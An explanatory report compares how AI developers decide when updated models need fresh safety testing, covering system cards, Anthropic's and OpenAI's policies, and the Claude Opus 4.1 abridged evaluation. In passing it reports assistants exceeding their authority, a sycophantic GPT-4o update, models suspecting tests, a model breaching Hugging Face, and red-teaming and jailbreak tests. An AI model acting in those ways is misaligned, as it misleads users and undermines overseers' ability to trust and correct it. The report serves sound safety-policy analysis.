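# Reduced Safety Testing for Incremental AI Model Updates, and Comparing Results Across System Cards

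## System cards, safety evaluations and what counts as a small update

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, usually when it releases the model. OpenAI describes its card for the GPT-5.6 models as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce their risks before deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is more than 120 pages long. Some developers call the document a model card. OpenAI says it used that name for its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download and run, because other people would build the systems around the models and decide how to keep them safe.

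Developers write the system cards for their own products. At Anthropic in 2025, one internal team tested the models for dangerous capabilities and reported its findings, and a second criticised the report. The chief executive and a designated officer then decided which level of safeguards each model needed. The public sees only part of this material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has some sections on safeguards that summarise an internal report and omit details that could help attackers.

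Cards also change after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, and within the month it rewrote parts of the alignment section, corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test, and added appendices on two more models and a new product. In September 2025, Anthropic corrected figures for a coding test in the Claude Opus 4 card, a month after publishing the correct ones in a document on Claude Opus 4.1.

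That separate document was an addendum, a shorter report on an updated or related model that refers to an earlier system card for the rest. An addendum may come out after the release it describes. OpenAI deployed a change to ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025 and published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on October 27. Readers can't always tell from the title whether a document is an addendum or a full system card. OpenAI calls *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) a system card and gives it its own page, but readers still need the original GPT-5.6 card for the threat models and most of the detail on safeguards.

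### Kinds of safety test

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, for example, measures skill at finding mistakes in laboratory work. Scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used, then introduced errors and described the failed results. The test has 52 procedures and 156 questions. Twelve other experts took it, and OpenAI uses the score of the 80th-percentile expert, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. Developers use several such results to help decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which their policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the indicative threshold on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI treated it as High.

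A behavioural evaluation tests what a model tends to do. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, judges the model's answers. Anthropic put tens of thousands of prompts to each of its 2025 models, many of them plain requests for harmful help, and graded the answers automatically. Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly 98.43% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 98.99% and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 98.96%. Scores this close to 100% are typical of a saturated test, which no longer distinguishes between models. OpenAI found its own standard tests of disallowed content relatively saturated and introduced harder ones, built around cases that its existing models handled badly.

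OpenAI runs those content tests on the model alone, without the filters and monitors used in deployment. Safeguard tests cover those filters and monitors. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, sent biological questions to GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards switched on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer of the harmless requests (95.3%, down from 99%), so a refusal rate means little without the share of harmless requests allowed.

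In red-teaming, testers play the attacker. OpenAI red-teamed dots, a set of always-on assistants that run on Astra and handle a user's email and other accounts. Human testers tried to extract private data by impersonating co-workers and marketplace websites. OpenAI also had an AI attacker, GPT-Red, write malicious emails and refine each one after seeing the response. None of its 2,638 valid attempts succeeded. The human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures, and OpenAI changed its rules on when the assistant must ask for confirmation. The human testers covered more kinds of task than the email attacks did, so the difference in results is only suggestive.

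A human uplift trial measures how much a model improves people's performance on a dangerous task, or on a harmless stand-in for one. For its 2025 card, Anthropic ran one on the acquisition of biological weapons. A related exercise in 2026, in which people worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 on 16-hour tasks, gives an idea of the labour involved. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of it. Of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished in the time without the model. Graders judged that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. These figures are estimates by participants and graders, whereas an experiment with a comparison group would measure the gain directly.

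Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside organisations that examined the model before release, Frontier Design and METR. METR is a research group that evaluates advanced AI systems.

Some kinds of test are much harder to repeat than others. TroubleshootingBench took experts a lot of time to build, but OpenAI applied the same 36.4% mark to GPT-5.6 in August 2026 and to GPT-6 Sol in September without asking the experts back. Automated red-teaming is just as easy to repeat, though it can take a lot of computing. One measured part of the work on Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours. An uplift trial needs new participants for every model. Expert red-teamers and outside assessors need access to the model and then time to learn how it behaves, which can take weeks. Uplift trials, expert red-teaming and outside assessments are therefore the obvious tests to drop when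 a developer wants to ship an update quickly.

A comprehensive evaluation is the full set of tests that a developer runs on a major release, including those that need human participants or outsiders. An abridged evaluation is a selection of those tests, run on an update. For the tests it omits, the developer often relies on a carried-over conclusion, a safety finding it applies to the new model because it assessed an earlier or stronger one. OpenAI did not test the August GPT-5.6 Sol for the ability to speed up AI research, reasoning that its capabilities resembled those of the July version, which had fallen below the High threshold. Saving labour is therefore not the only reason to omit a test. Developers' policies also contain formal triggers for new testing. Some are expressed in effective compute, a measure of how far a model has advanced that adjusts training computation for better algorithms.

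### How a released model is made, and where an update can change it

A language model first learns language and much of its knowledge from a very large body of text, in a stage called pre-training. For Claude Opus 4, that text included public web pages up to March 2025. Later training shapes how the model behaves. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 using human feedback and written principles, and also trained it to have selected character traits. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train its models to reason before they answer.

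During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive points. Anthropic tested many checkpoints of Claude Opus 4, including some without the training against harmful answers, and found that some did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomous work. As a precaution, it included the scores of all the checkpoints in the report for its decision-makers. It based the level of safeguards on the capabilities of the versions it was preparing to release and on trends during training. For its August update, OpenAI took its cybersecurity results from near-final checkpoints and reported that it had added no training aimed at cyber skills between those and the models it released. Anthropic's experience suggests that such an assurance is worth checking, since skills can shift between checkpoints.

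The developer gives the finished model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The developer also chooses settings, such as how much the model reasons before it replies. The outermost layer is safeguards: classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, access limits, and account suspensions.

An update can enter at any of these points. New pre-training generally yields a new model. Further training after that can change behaviour while leaving most of the model's knowledge in place, and a revised system prompt or a new classifier changes what users experience without changing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model under two names. Fable is for general use and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is open only to vetted users.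 At launch, GPT-5 consisted of several models and a router that picked one of them for each question. The *GPT-5 System Card* says that OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals from users, so the mix of models behind the name could change without a new release.

Outsiders seldom learn at which stage a change happened. For example, OpenAI describes the data and training of the August GPT-5.6 models in almost the same general terms it used three months earlier for a different model.

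### Releases that look small

An incremental update is a release that its developer presents as a modest change to an existing model, whatever its version number. Several different kinds of release can look like an incremental update. The examples below draw on the Astra and August documents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of its safety reports.

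| Kind of release | Example | What it is | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point version | Claude Opus 5.5 | An upgrade to Claude Opus 5 | A full system card |
| Dated update under an unchanged name | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | A new version for everyday chat | A separate card that leans on the GPT-5.6 card |
| Specialised variant | GPT-6 Cyber | A GPT-6 model for security work | Its own system card |
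| Cheaper sibling | GPT-6 Luna | A faster, less costly relative of GPT-6 Astra | An appendix to the Astra card |
| New product on the same model | dots | Always-on assistants that run on GPT-6 Astra | An appendix to the Astra card |

The last row shows that risk can change while the model stays the same. Dots work for long periods on loosely defined goals, and OpenAI wrote new tests for this kind of work. In one test, when OpenAI raised the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs in which the assistant exceeded its authority rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. OpenAI rated these lapses as moderate and saw no severe ones.

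A model's name does not measure the size of an update. In May 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, a quick model for ordinary conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that the model's baseline, the earlier model used for comparison, was GPT-5.3 Instant because there is no GPT-5.4 Instant. GPT-5.5 Instant was also the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity, although it based the cybersecurity rating on runs with far more reasoning effort than the product uses.

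In August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT's ordinary chat under the same names, while the July versions stayed in use in ChatGPT Work and Codex, its coding tool. The system card identifies each version by month, and readers need the month to know which model a "GPT-5.6 Sol" safety score describes. The baseline also varies by test. For disallowed content, OpenAI compares the August Sol with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in chat. For refusals of dangerous biology requests, it also includes the July Sol, which scored 0.943 on the most severe prompts, compared with 0.954 for the August version.

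The size of the jump in version number is no better a guide to how much a model has changed. GPT-6 Sol came a whole version after GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI found no clear improvement in its cyber capabilities and gave it the same risk ratings. GPT-6.1 Terra sounds like a minor revision and costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Terra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that it reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, while OpenAI had rated the older Terra as High. The article also reports that it solved 50.3% of the tasks in a coding test, compared with a published score of 21.5% for the older model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.1 Terra* quotes OpenAI as calling it a "significant step up", so by OpenAI's own account the update was not incremental. OpenAI still documented it in an addendum to the Astra card.

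The easiest way to compare a new version with an old one is to use a re-run baseline, an earlier model that the developer tests again with the same current test. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it revised several alignment tests and reported a new score for Astra beside those of GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Even then, the result may be inconclusive. The August GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its baseline in simulated conversations about self-harm, an offline evaluation, which uses prepared prompts or scenarios. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in online measurement, which observes behaviour in real use, and said it would investigate the disparity. Evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model suspects a test, also makes comparison harder because the suspicion may change how the model behaves. On one shared set of coding tasks, OpenAI found such signs in 4.76% of GPT-6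 Sol's runs and 2.56% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

People who rely on system cards need to know whether less testing is enough when the change to a model is small, and whether they can tell from the published scores if the new version is safer than the one it replaces.

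## The rules that decide when an updated model must be tested again

Developers decide how to test an update partly by following safety policies they write themselves. These policies cover the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic's equivalent covers catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. Such a policy can exempt an update from a weapons test, but it doesn't specify whether the developer should also test the update for flattery or bad medical advice.

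Even when company policy requires no new tests for an update, the company may still have legal duties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework, and the company addresses the requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 in other documents.

### Anthropic's 2025 rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, took effect on May 14, 2025 and was in force when the company released Claude Opus 4.1 that August. Under it, Anthropic would "routinely" carry out a preliminary assessment of new models, and of existing ones as needed, to determine whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. If so, the model needed its own comprehensive assessment; otherwise, no further testing was necessary.

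A model counted as notably more capable if it met at least one of two conditions:

- It did notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic defined as a gain of 4 times or more in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for instance with better prompts or software that lets it act as an agent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment when neither condition applied.

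Anthropic defined effective compute by a model's results rather than by the amount of computation used to train it. Suppose a developer knows from earlier models how scores on a coding test rise with training compute. If a new model reaches the score expected at four times the baseline model's compute, its effective compute has grown 4×, whether the developer used more training compute or found a better algorithm. Anthropic planned to track the measure during pre-training, on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and kept the right to replace it.

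This definition suits new models better than updates, because it describes the gains of a pre-trained model and many updates come from later training. Anthropic had no metric for gains from later training, so it measured them in calendar time. For a typical update, the six-month condition was probably the one that mattered. Calendar time is a crude substitute, since a developer can make a large gain in two months or very little in six.

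A comprehensive assessment required much more work than the preliminary check. Anthropic had to identify the most likely ways people could misuse the model and test whether the model had the necessary skills. It also had to try hard to elicit those skills, using versions without the training that makes a model refuse, and forecast how results might change before the next round of testing. The company aimed to finish within about a month after a model became notably more capable.

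The first version of the policy, from 2023, required Anthropic to test every three months. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter one had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) also admits that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days late, and says the delay gave its teams time to produce better ones.

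In the same revision, Anthropic dropped another safeguard, the 6× buffer that the 2023 policy had called for between the model under test and the capability threshold. That buffer would justify waiting for a 4× gain before testing again, because if a model six times further along would still be below the threshold, one less than four times further along should be too. Anthropic concluded that the science of evaluations was too immature to predict the right buffer with confidence, and it settled for informal forecasts. Without an established buffer, 4× is only a convenient testing interval, and a model could cross a threshold within it. The 2025 text partly accounted for this risk. When a model was barely below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4× until stronger safeguards were in place.

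### Why the point of comparison matters

Anthropic's rule compared each model with the last one it had comprehensively assessed, which was not necessarily the previous release. This makes a large difference when updates are small and frequent. Suppose a developer comprehensively assesses a model and then releases five updates, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The fifth update has only 1.5 times the effective compute of the fourth, but about 7.6 times that of the assessed model.

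| Update | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| 2 | 1.5× | 2.3× |
| 3 | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| 4 | 1.5× | 5.1× |
| 5 | 1.5× | 7.6× |

If the developer compares each update only with its predecessor, all five pass without a comprehensive assessment, although the last is 7.6 times ahead of the model that had one. If the developer instead compares each update with the last model that had a comprehensive assessment, the fourth update exceeds 4× and triggers a new one. The fifth update is then compared with the fourth, and is only 1.5 times ahead of it.

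A series of *n* updates with a gain of *g* each compounds to a total gain of *g* to the power *n*. Updates of 1.2× reach the 4× limit at the eighth release, and updates of 2× reach it at the second. If each model were compared only with its predecessor, updates with gains below 4× would never trigger a comprehensive assessment, however many there were. Two updates of 3.9× each would avoid one despite a total gain of about 15×. The anchor stops a developer from avoiding a comprehensive assessment by dividing one large step into several small ones.

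The arithmetic assumes that the developer can measure the gains. On a saturated test, even a much more capable model will show almost no gain. Weak elicitation, where testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, also causes errors. If it affects the new model, the gain looks too small and the comprehensive assessment comes late, but if it affected the anchor, the gain looks too large and the assessment comes early.

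Anthropic reported this problem in its 2024 review, which said that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers sample several answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in steps. It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. In a comment on the LessWrong post *anthropic rewrote its rsp*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote instead that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds for the risk of crossing them to be low. That argument becomes weaker as models approach the thresholds.

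The same discussion includes an objection to the word "routinely". Anthropic promised to check routinely whether six months had passed or the 4× limit had been reached, but it set no deadline for the check. The objection is fair, because the six-month condition has no effect until someone checks it. The critic would have preferred a plain commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months, but version 2.2 kept the wording.

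### What replaced the rule in 2026

Anthropic removed the 4× trigger when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. Under this version, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. The report contains capability and alignment evaluations for each model, describes the safeguards and assesses the overall risk. Unlike a system card, it does not accompany each release.

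Version 3.0 had a rule for models released between Risk Reports. If Anthropic judged that a new public model was significantly more capable than any model in the most recent report, it had to publish a discussion, in the system card or elsewhere, of how the new model changed the analysis. The baseline for comparison was therefore the most recent Risk Report, which would be at most about six months old.

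Anthropic refined the provision in version 3.3, in May 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, requires Anthropic to publish a new analysis when it deploys a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in a Risk Report, system card or other public document. For a model that it uses only internally, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed.

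Under the new wording, the point of comparison could move with every release. If Anthropic publishes a short risk analysis in the system card for each of the five updates in the earlier example, each update is compared with the one before it, and none is more than 1.5 times ahead. If it publishes no analysis for the first few, the gains accumulate as they did under the 2025 rule. A developer that publishes a little about every update could therefore face fewer demands for a fresh analysis than one that publishes nothing. This depends largely on how thorough an analysis must be to count, which the provision doesn't specify.

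Regular Risk Reports limit how long a series of small changes can go unexamined. Even if no single update triggers an analysis, the next report must cover every publicly deployed model, so the gap should not be much more than six months. Some delay is possible because a report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models as a group to avoid repetition, as long as it justifies the grouping, so a Risk Report can also contain carried-over conclusions.

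Version 3.4 does not give a number for "significantly more capable." The 4× figure was imperfect and hard to measure, but people inside and outside the company could check against it. Anthropic could report that it had missed its old three-month deadline by three days because the deadline was exact. A dispute about whether a gain was significant would be much harder to resolve.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Such a report examines whether a model might work against the people who use or oversee it. Anthropic published the first in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. It explained that it was becoming difficult to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would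 like. Comparing each new model with the same older one keeps the baseline from shifting with each update, although deciding whether a model "clearly exceeds" it still requires judgement.

### Which updates OpenAI's framework covers

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, covers a new or updated release if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks at that level. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, and the evidence that they work. The framework sets no compute figure or calendar interval for retesting.

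OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- any agentic system, including one for internal use, that substantially extends the frontier of capability
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or adding major features, if it makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable
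- incremental updates or distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

In a footnote, OpenAI adds that models it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Distilling usually means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

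The provision on incremental updates is somewhat circular, because the most reliable way to discover an unexpected increase in capability is to test for it. For the provision to work, OpenAI has to run at least some tests on an update before it knows whether the framework covers it, and the framework doesn't list those tests. It also doesn't specify the baseline for the increase. If OpenAI compared each update with its predecessor, the series of 1.5× gains would pass under this provision too.

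The general criterion is sounder because it depends on how close a deployment is to a fixed level of danger, regardless of how many updates came before. The criterion covers a fifth small update that might reach High in a new category, even if it didn't cover the first four. But to apply it well, OpenAI needs a good idea of how far its current model is from the threshold, which comes from earlier tests.

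The footnote matters less than it did in 2025, because it applies only to updates of models rated below High. OpenAI has since rated several of its models as High in biology, cybersecurity or both. When it updates one of these, OpenAI has to ask whether the new version could plausibly reach Critical, or reach High in a category where the older version fell short. For the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, one such category was the ability to speed up AI research. If neither is plausible, the existing Safeguards Report may be enough. OpenAI says that many safeguards can be reused, and that most deployments may need few new ones and little new stress-testing.

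### Automated tests first, human tests if needed

OpenAI divides capability evaluations into Scalable Evaluations and Deep Dives. Scalable Evaluations are automated tests of skills that approximate a dangerous capability. Each has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance at which a model may have reached High or Critical capability. The threshold for TroubleshootingBench is 36.4%. Deep Dives provide further evidence through expert red-teaming, consultations, laboratory studies or independent assessors.

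OpenAI separates automated tests from Deep Dives because Deep Dives take more labour. In 2025, it observed that advances in reasoning allowed it to improve models with less training than before, and so to release them more often. It wanted automated tests that could keep up with this pace, and periodic Deep Dives to confirm that the automated tests were still reliable.

Before release, every covered model goes through the Scalable Evaluations. Staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, it may decide that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a Deep Dive when it needs more evidence. The group considers how reliable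 each test is as well as the scores, so the scores alone don't determine its decision.

Even an update that the framework covers can therefore go through the whole process without new human testing. This is reasonable as long as the automated tests are sensitive enough. If they miss a dangerous skill, the group has less reason to request the Deep Dive that would have revealed it. The periodic Deep Dives on other models offer some protection, but they may give little evidence about a skill that first appeared in the update.

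OpenAI tries to make the automated tests demanding by using the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It still treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model might do in practice, because people keep finding better ways to use models. By this logic, a model may need a new test even if it hasn't changed. OpenAI commits to reassessing its evaluations as techniques improve, but only "as needed". Anthropic's 2025 rule addressed the same problem with its six-month condition, under which better elicitation could make an existing model due for reassessment.

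When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The group also makes recommendations on safeguards and deployment. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The framework provides for public disclosure of the results for "major deployments", so a minor update could meet its terms without any published results. However, OpenAI has issued separate cards for updates such as the August GPT-5.6 models.

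### OpenAI's revision of the framework

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that none of its models had reached the Critical level and that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before one did. In August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework, much of which dates back to 2023, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI announced the rewrite after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company said the changes were part of a wider tightening of standards and not solely a response to the breach.

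Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without needing human guidance at each stage.

A model rated High must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical must also have them during development. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the standard. OpenAI would therefore have to consider the risk of a later version of such a model when it began the additional training, because waiting until just before release to decide which tests to run would be too late.

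The practices OpenAI announced in August fit this approach. They include closer monitoring throughout development, earlier work on alignment and security, and stricter safeguards when the company scales up post-training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections by stage. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely when staff start to use a model, and guards against misuse and misalignment once the public has access.

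Continuous monitoring could help most with small updates, because it runs whether or not anyone decides a release is large enough to test. But OpenAI still needs a rule for when to repeat capability evaluations, which measure what a determined attacker could do with a model. Monitoring only records what the model does during training or internal use.

### The case for proportionate testing

Some advocates of closer oversight also accept that not every update needs the full set of tests. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* makes this case. The article appears on the OECD's AI policy site but does not represent the OECD's views. It draws on research by The Future Society, a civil-society organisation, into 143 changelogs (developers' lists of changes to their products) from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025.

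The Future Society sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice. It found that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk by adding features, increasing capability or widening deployment. Only 4.8% focused on improving safety and security. Updated models were also, on average, 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than at their first release.

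These figures show that updates often matter, but not how much danger they created, because the researchers classified changes by type and did not test whether each one had made a model more harmful. For example, making a chatbot available on a new kind of phone counts as a possible increase in risk because more people can use it. The total behind the percentages is also a little uncertain, since 61.1% of 143 is not a whole number. One changelog may have contained several updates.

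The article proposes three levels of treatment:

- Updates that expand capabilities, add features or extend a model to new platforms should trigger a comprehensive risk assessment.
- Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools could have a simplified assessment or none.
- Policymakers and developers should encourage updates that improve safety.

It also recommends clear thresholds for new assessments, standard documentation for all changes, and monitoring of how updates affect behaviour over time. It draws a comparison with aircraft and medical devices, where a substantial modification leads to a targeted reassessment, and cites the EU Code's approach to "safely derived models" as another precedent. By analogy, a developer would not have to restart the assessment if an update neither increased a model's capabilities nor weakened its safety features.

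The developers' experience supports the general idea. Anthropic found that testing every three months left too little time for better testing, and OpenAI wanted automated evaluations because it was releasing models more often. Extensive testing could also delay updates that fix safety problems.

The proposed top level may be too broad, however. It includes changes as small as a longer maximum answer for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If about 61% of 143 updates needed a comprehensive assessment, the five developers would have to do about 87 in 16 months, or roughly one a month each. Anthropic struggled to do them well at a rate of one every three months. The scheme would be practical only if a comprehensive assessment of a new phone app were much lighter than Anthropic's assessment of a more capable model, or if one assessment could cover several updates.

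The company rules and the proposal lead to different results for the same release. The table applies them to four hypothetical updates.

| Update | Anthropic policy, version 2.2 | Anthropic policy, version 3.4 | OpenAI framework, 2025 | Proposal on the OECD site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1.5× gain two months after a full assessment | No further tests unless the officer asks | Probably no separate analysis; included in the next Risk Report | Covered if it could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Simplified assessment or none |
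| The fourth such gain in a row, 5.1× in total | Comprehensive assessment | Depends on whether Anthropic published analyses of the first three | Same criterion; no rule on accumulated gains | Comprehensive if it counts as expanded capability |
| A major new feature on an unchanged model | No full assessment until six months of elicitation gains accumulate, unless the officer asks | Probably no separate analysis; included in the next Risk Report | Covered if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply | Comprehensive assessment |
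| Worse behaviour with no gain in capability | No further tests unless the officer asks | No separate analysis; alignment tests in the next Risk Report | Usually not covered; a review if safeguards appear to be failing | No clear level; monitoring over time |

The last row is the weakest point of these rules. The main triggers are meant to catch increases in capability, but an update can make a model behave worse without making it more capable. The article opens with such a case, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. ChatGPT had praised a user who reported giving up prescribed medication. A 4× rule would not have detected this change, and neither would a test of how close the model was to helping someone build a weapon. Developers run behavioural evaluations on updates, but the capability triggers don't require them.

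### Who decides that a change is small

Under both companies' policies, the developer judges its own update. Anthropic determines whether a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. The developer also has a commercial reason to prefer a quick answer, because a comprehensive assessment can take weeks and may lead to expensive safeguards or a delay.

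It is also hard to detect when a developer has wrongly classified an update as small, because the developer doesn't run the tests that would have exposed the mistake. Wrongly classifying an update as large only leads to some unnecessary testing, which shows that little has changed. Outsiders therefore see fewer results in the cases where they would most like to check the developer's judgement. The Future Society's proposal does not remove this difficulty. The organization acknowledges that the challenge is to define and measure changes so that large jumps in capability don't escape review.

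Leaving the first decision to the developer has practical advantages. Its staff know what they changed, have access to the model before release and can run automated tests as part of their normal work. An outside body would need the same access and enough time to use it, which could delay even trivial corrections.

Staff at Anthropic can anonymously report suspected violations of its policy, and staff at OpenAI can request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewers assess compliance, not whether Anthropic's conclusions were correct. They could easily check whether a Risk Report appeared within six months, but would find it harder to judge whether Anthropic should have called a particular model significantly more capable.

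Anthropic accepts in the same document that self-assessment has limits, because one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are adequate. It adds that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so a developer would not need a new one for every release. Outsiders could then review the category's limits in advance, including the total gain allowed since the last full assessment, and the developer could freely release small updates within those limits.

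## Claude Opus 4.1: an abridged evaluation set beside the full one

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2025, at the same price as Claude Opus 4, the model it updated. In its launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), the company described gains in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks (work in many steps with software tools) and promised larger improvements within weeks. Anthropic has since replaced both the model and the testing rule, but the release is still a useful case because the company stated unusually plainly, in its 22-page *System Card Addendum* (2025), which tests it left out. Readers can compare this abridged evaluation with the comprehensive one it builds on, in the much longer May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

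### Why the tests were voluntary

Under the policy then in force, Opus 4.1 needed a comprehensive assessment only if it was notably more capable than Opus 4. The policy defined this as either a gain of at least 4× in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated finetuning and other capability elicitation. Anthropic concluded that the update met neither condition and described the tests it ran as voluntary. The six-month condition is easy to check, because Opus 4 had gone through its own assessment at most about three months earlier. The 4× condition is harder to check, because Anthropic gives no estimate of the gain in effective compute. It instead cites the results of the voluntary tests to support its argument that the improvements were incremental. Without those tests, readers would have had only Anthropic's word and a few coding benchmarks as evidence that the update was small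 enough not to need them.

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). It released Opus 4 at ASL-3 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4.1 kept the same level. Even if the update had given somewhat more help of this kind, the level would have stayed the same, since only evidence of ASL-4 capabilities would have required stronger safeguards. ASL-4 concerns substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme in biology and, in AI research, the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company focused its August capability evaluations on ruling out ASL-4.

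### What Anthropic ran and what it left out

For these catastrophic risks, Anthropic used only automated tests in August and gave low priority to saturated ones. Its safeguards team ran what it called an abridged version of its usual evaluations, and its alignment researchers did a "lightweight follow-up". The table compares the two documents. "No result" means Anthropic published no August result and did not say whether it had run the test.

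| Test area | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful and harmless requests | Tens of thousands of prompts in several languages | In part: English only, with some new prompts and policy areas |
| Ambiguous requests | Human raters judged the answers | No result |
| Long conversations about prohibited topics | Thousands, some conducted by policy experts | No result |
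| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) | StrongREJECT, a standard test | No result |
| Child safety | Single questions, ambiguous requests and long conversations | Apparently in full, with similar methods |
| Bias | Political prompt pairs, open-ended questions about identity groups and a standard question set | In part: no result for the open-ended questions |
| Misuse of agents and hidden instructions | Three areas of testing | Apparently in full, in the same three areas |
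| Automated alignment audit | 414 conversations from 207 scenarios | Automated only: 1,160 conversations from 290 scenarios |
| Other alignment tests | Sabotage, sycophancy, honesty of reasoning, a company-wide exercise and an outside assessment | In part: one blackmail scenario |
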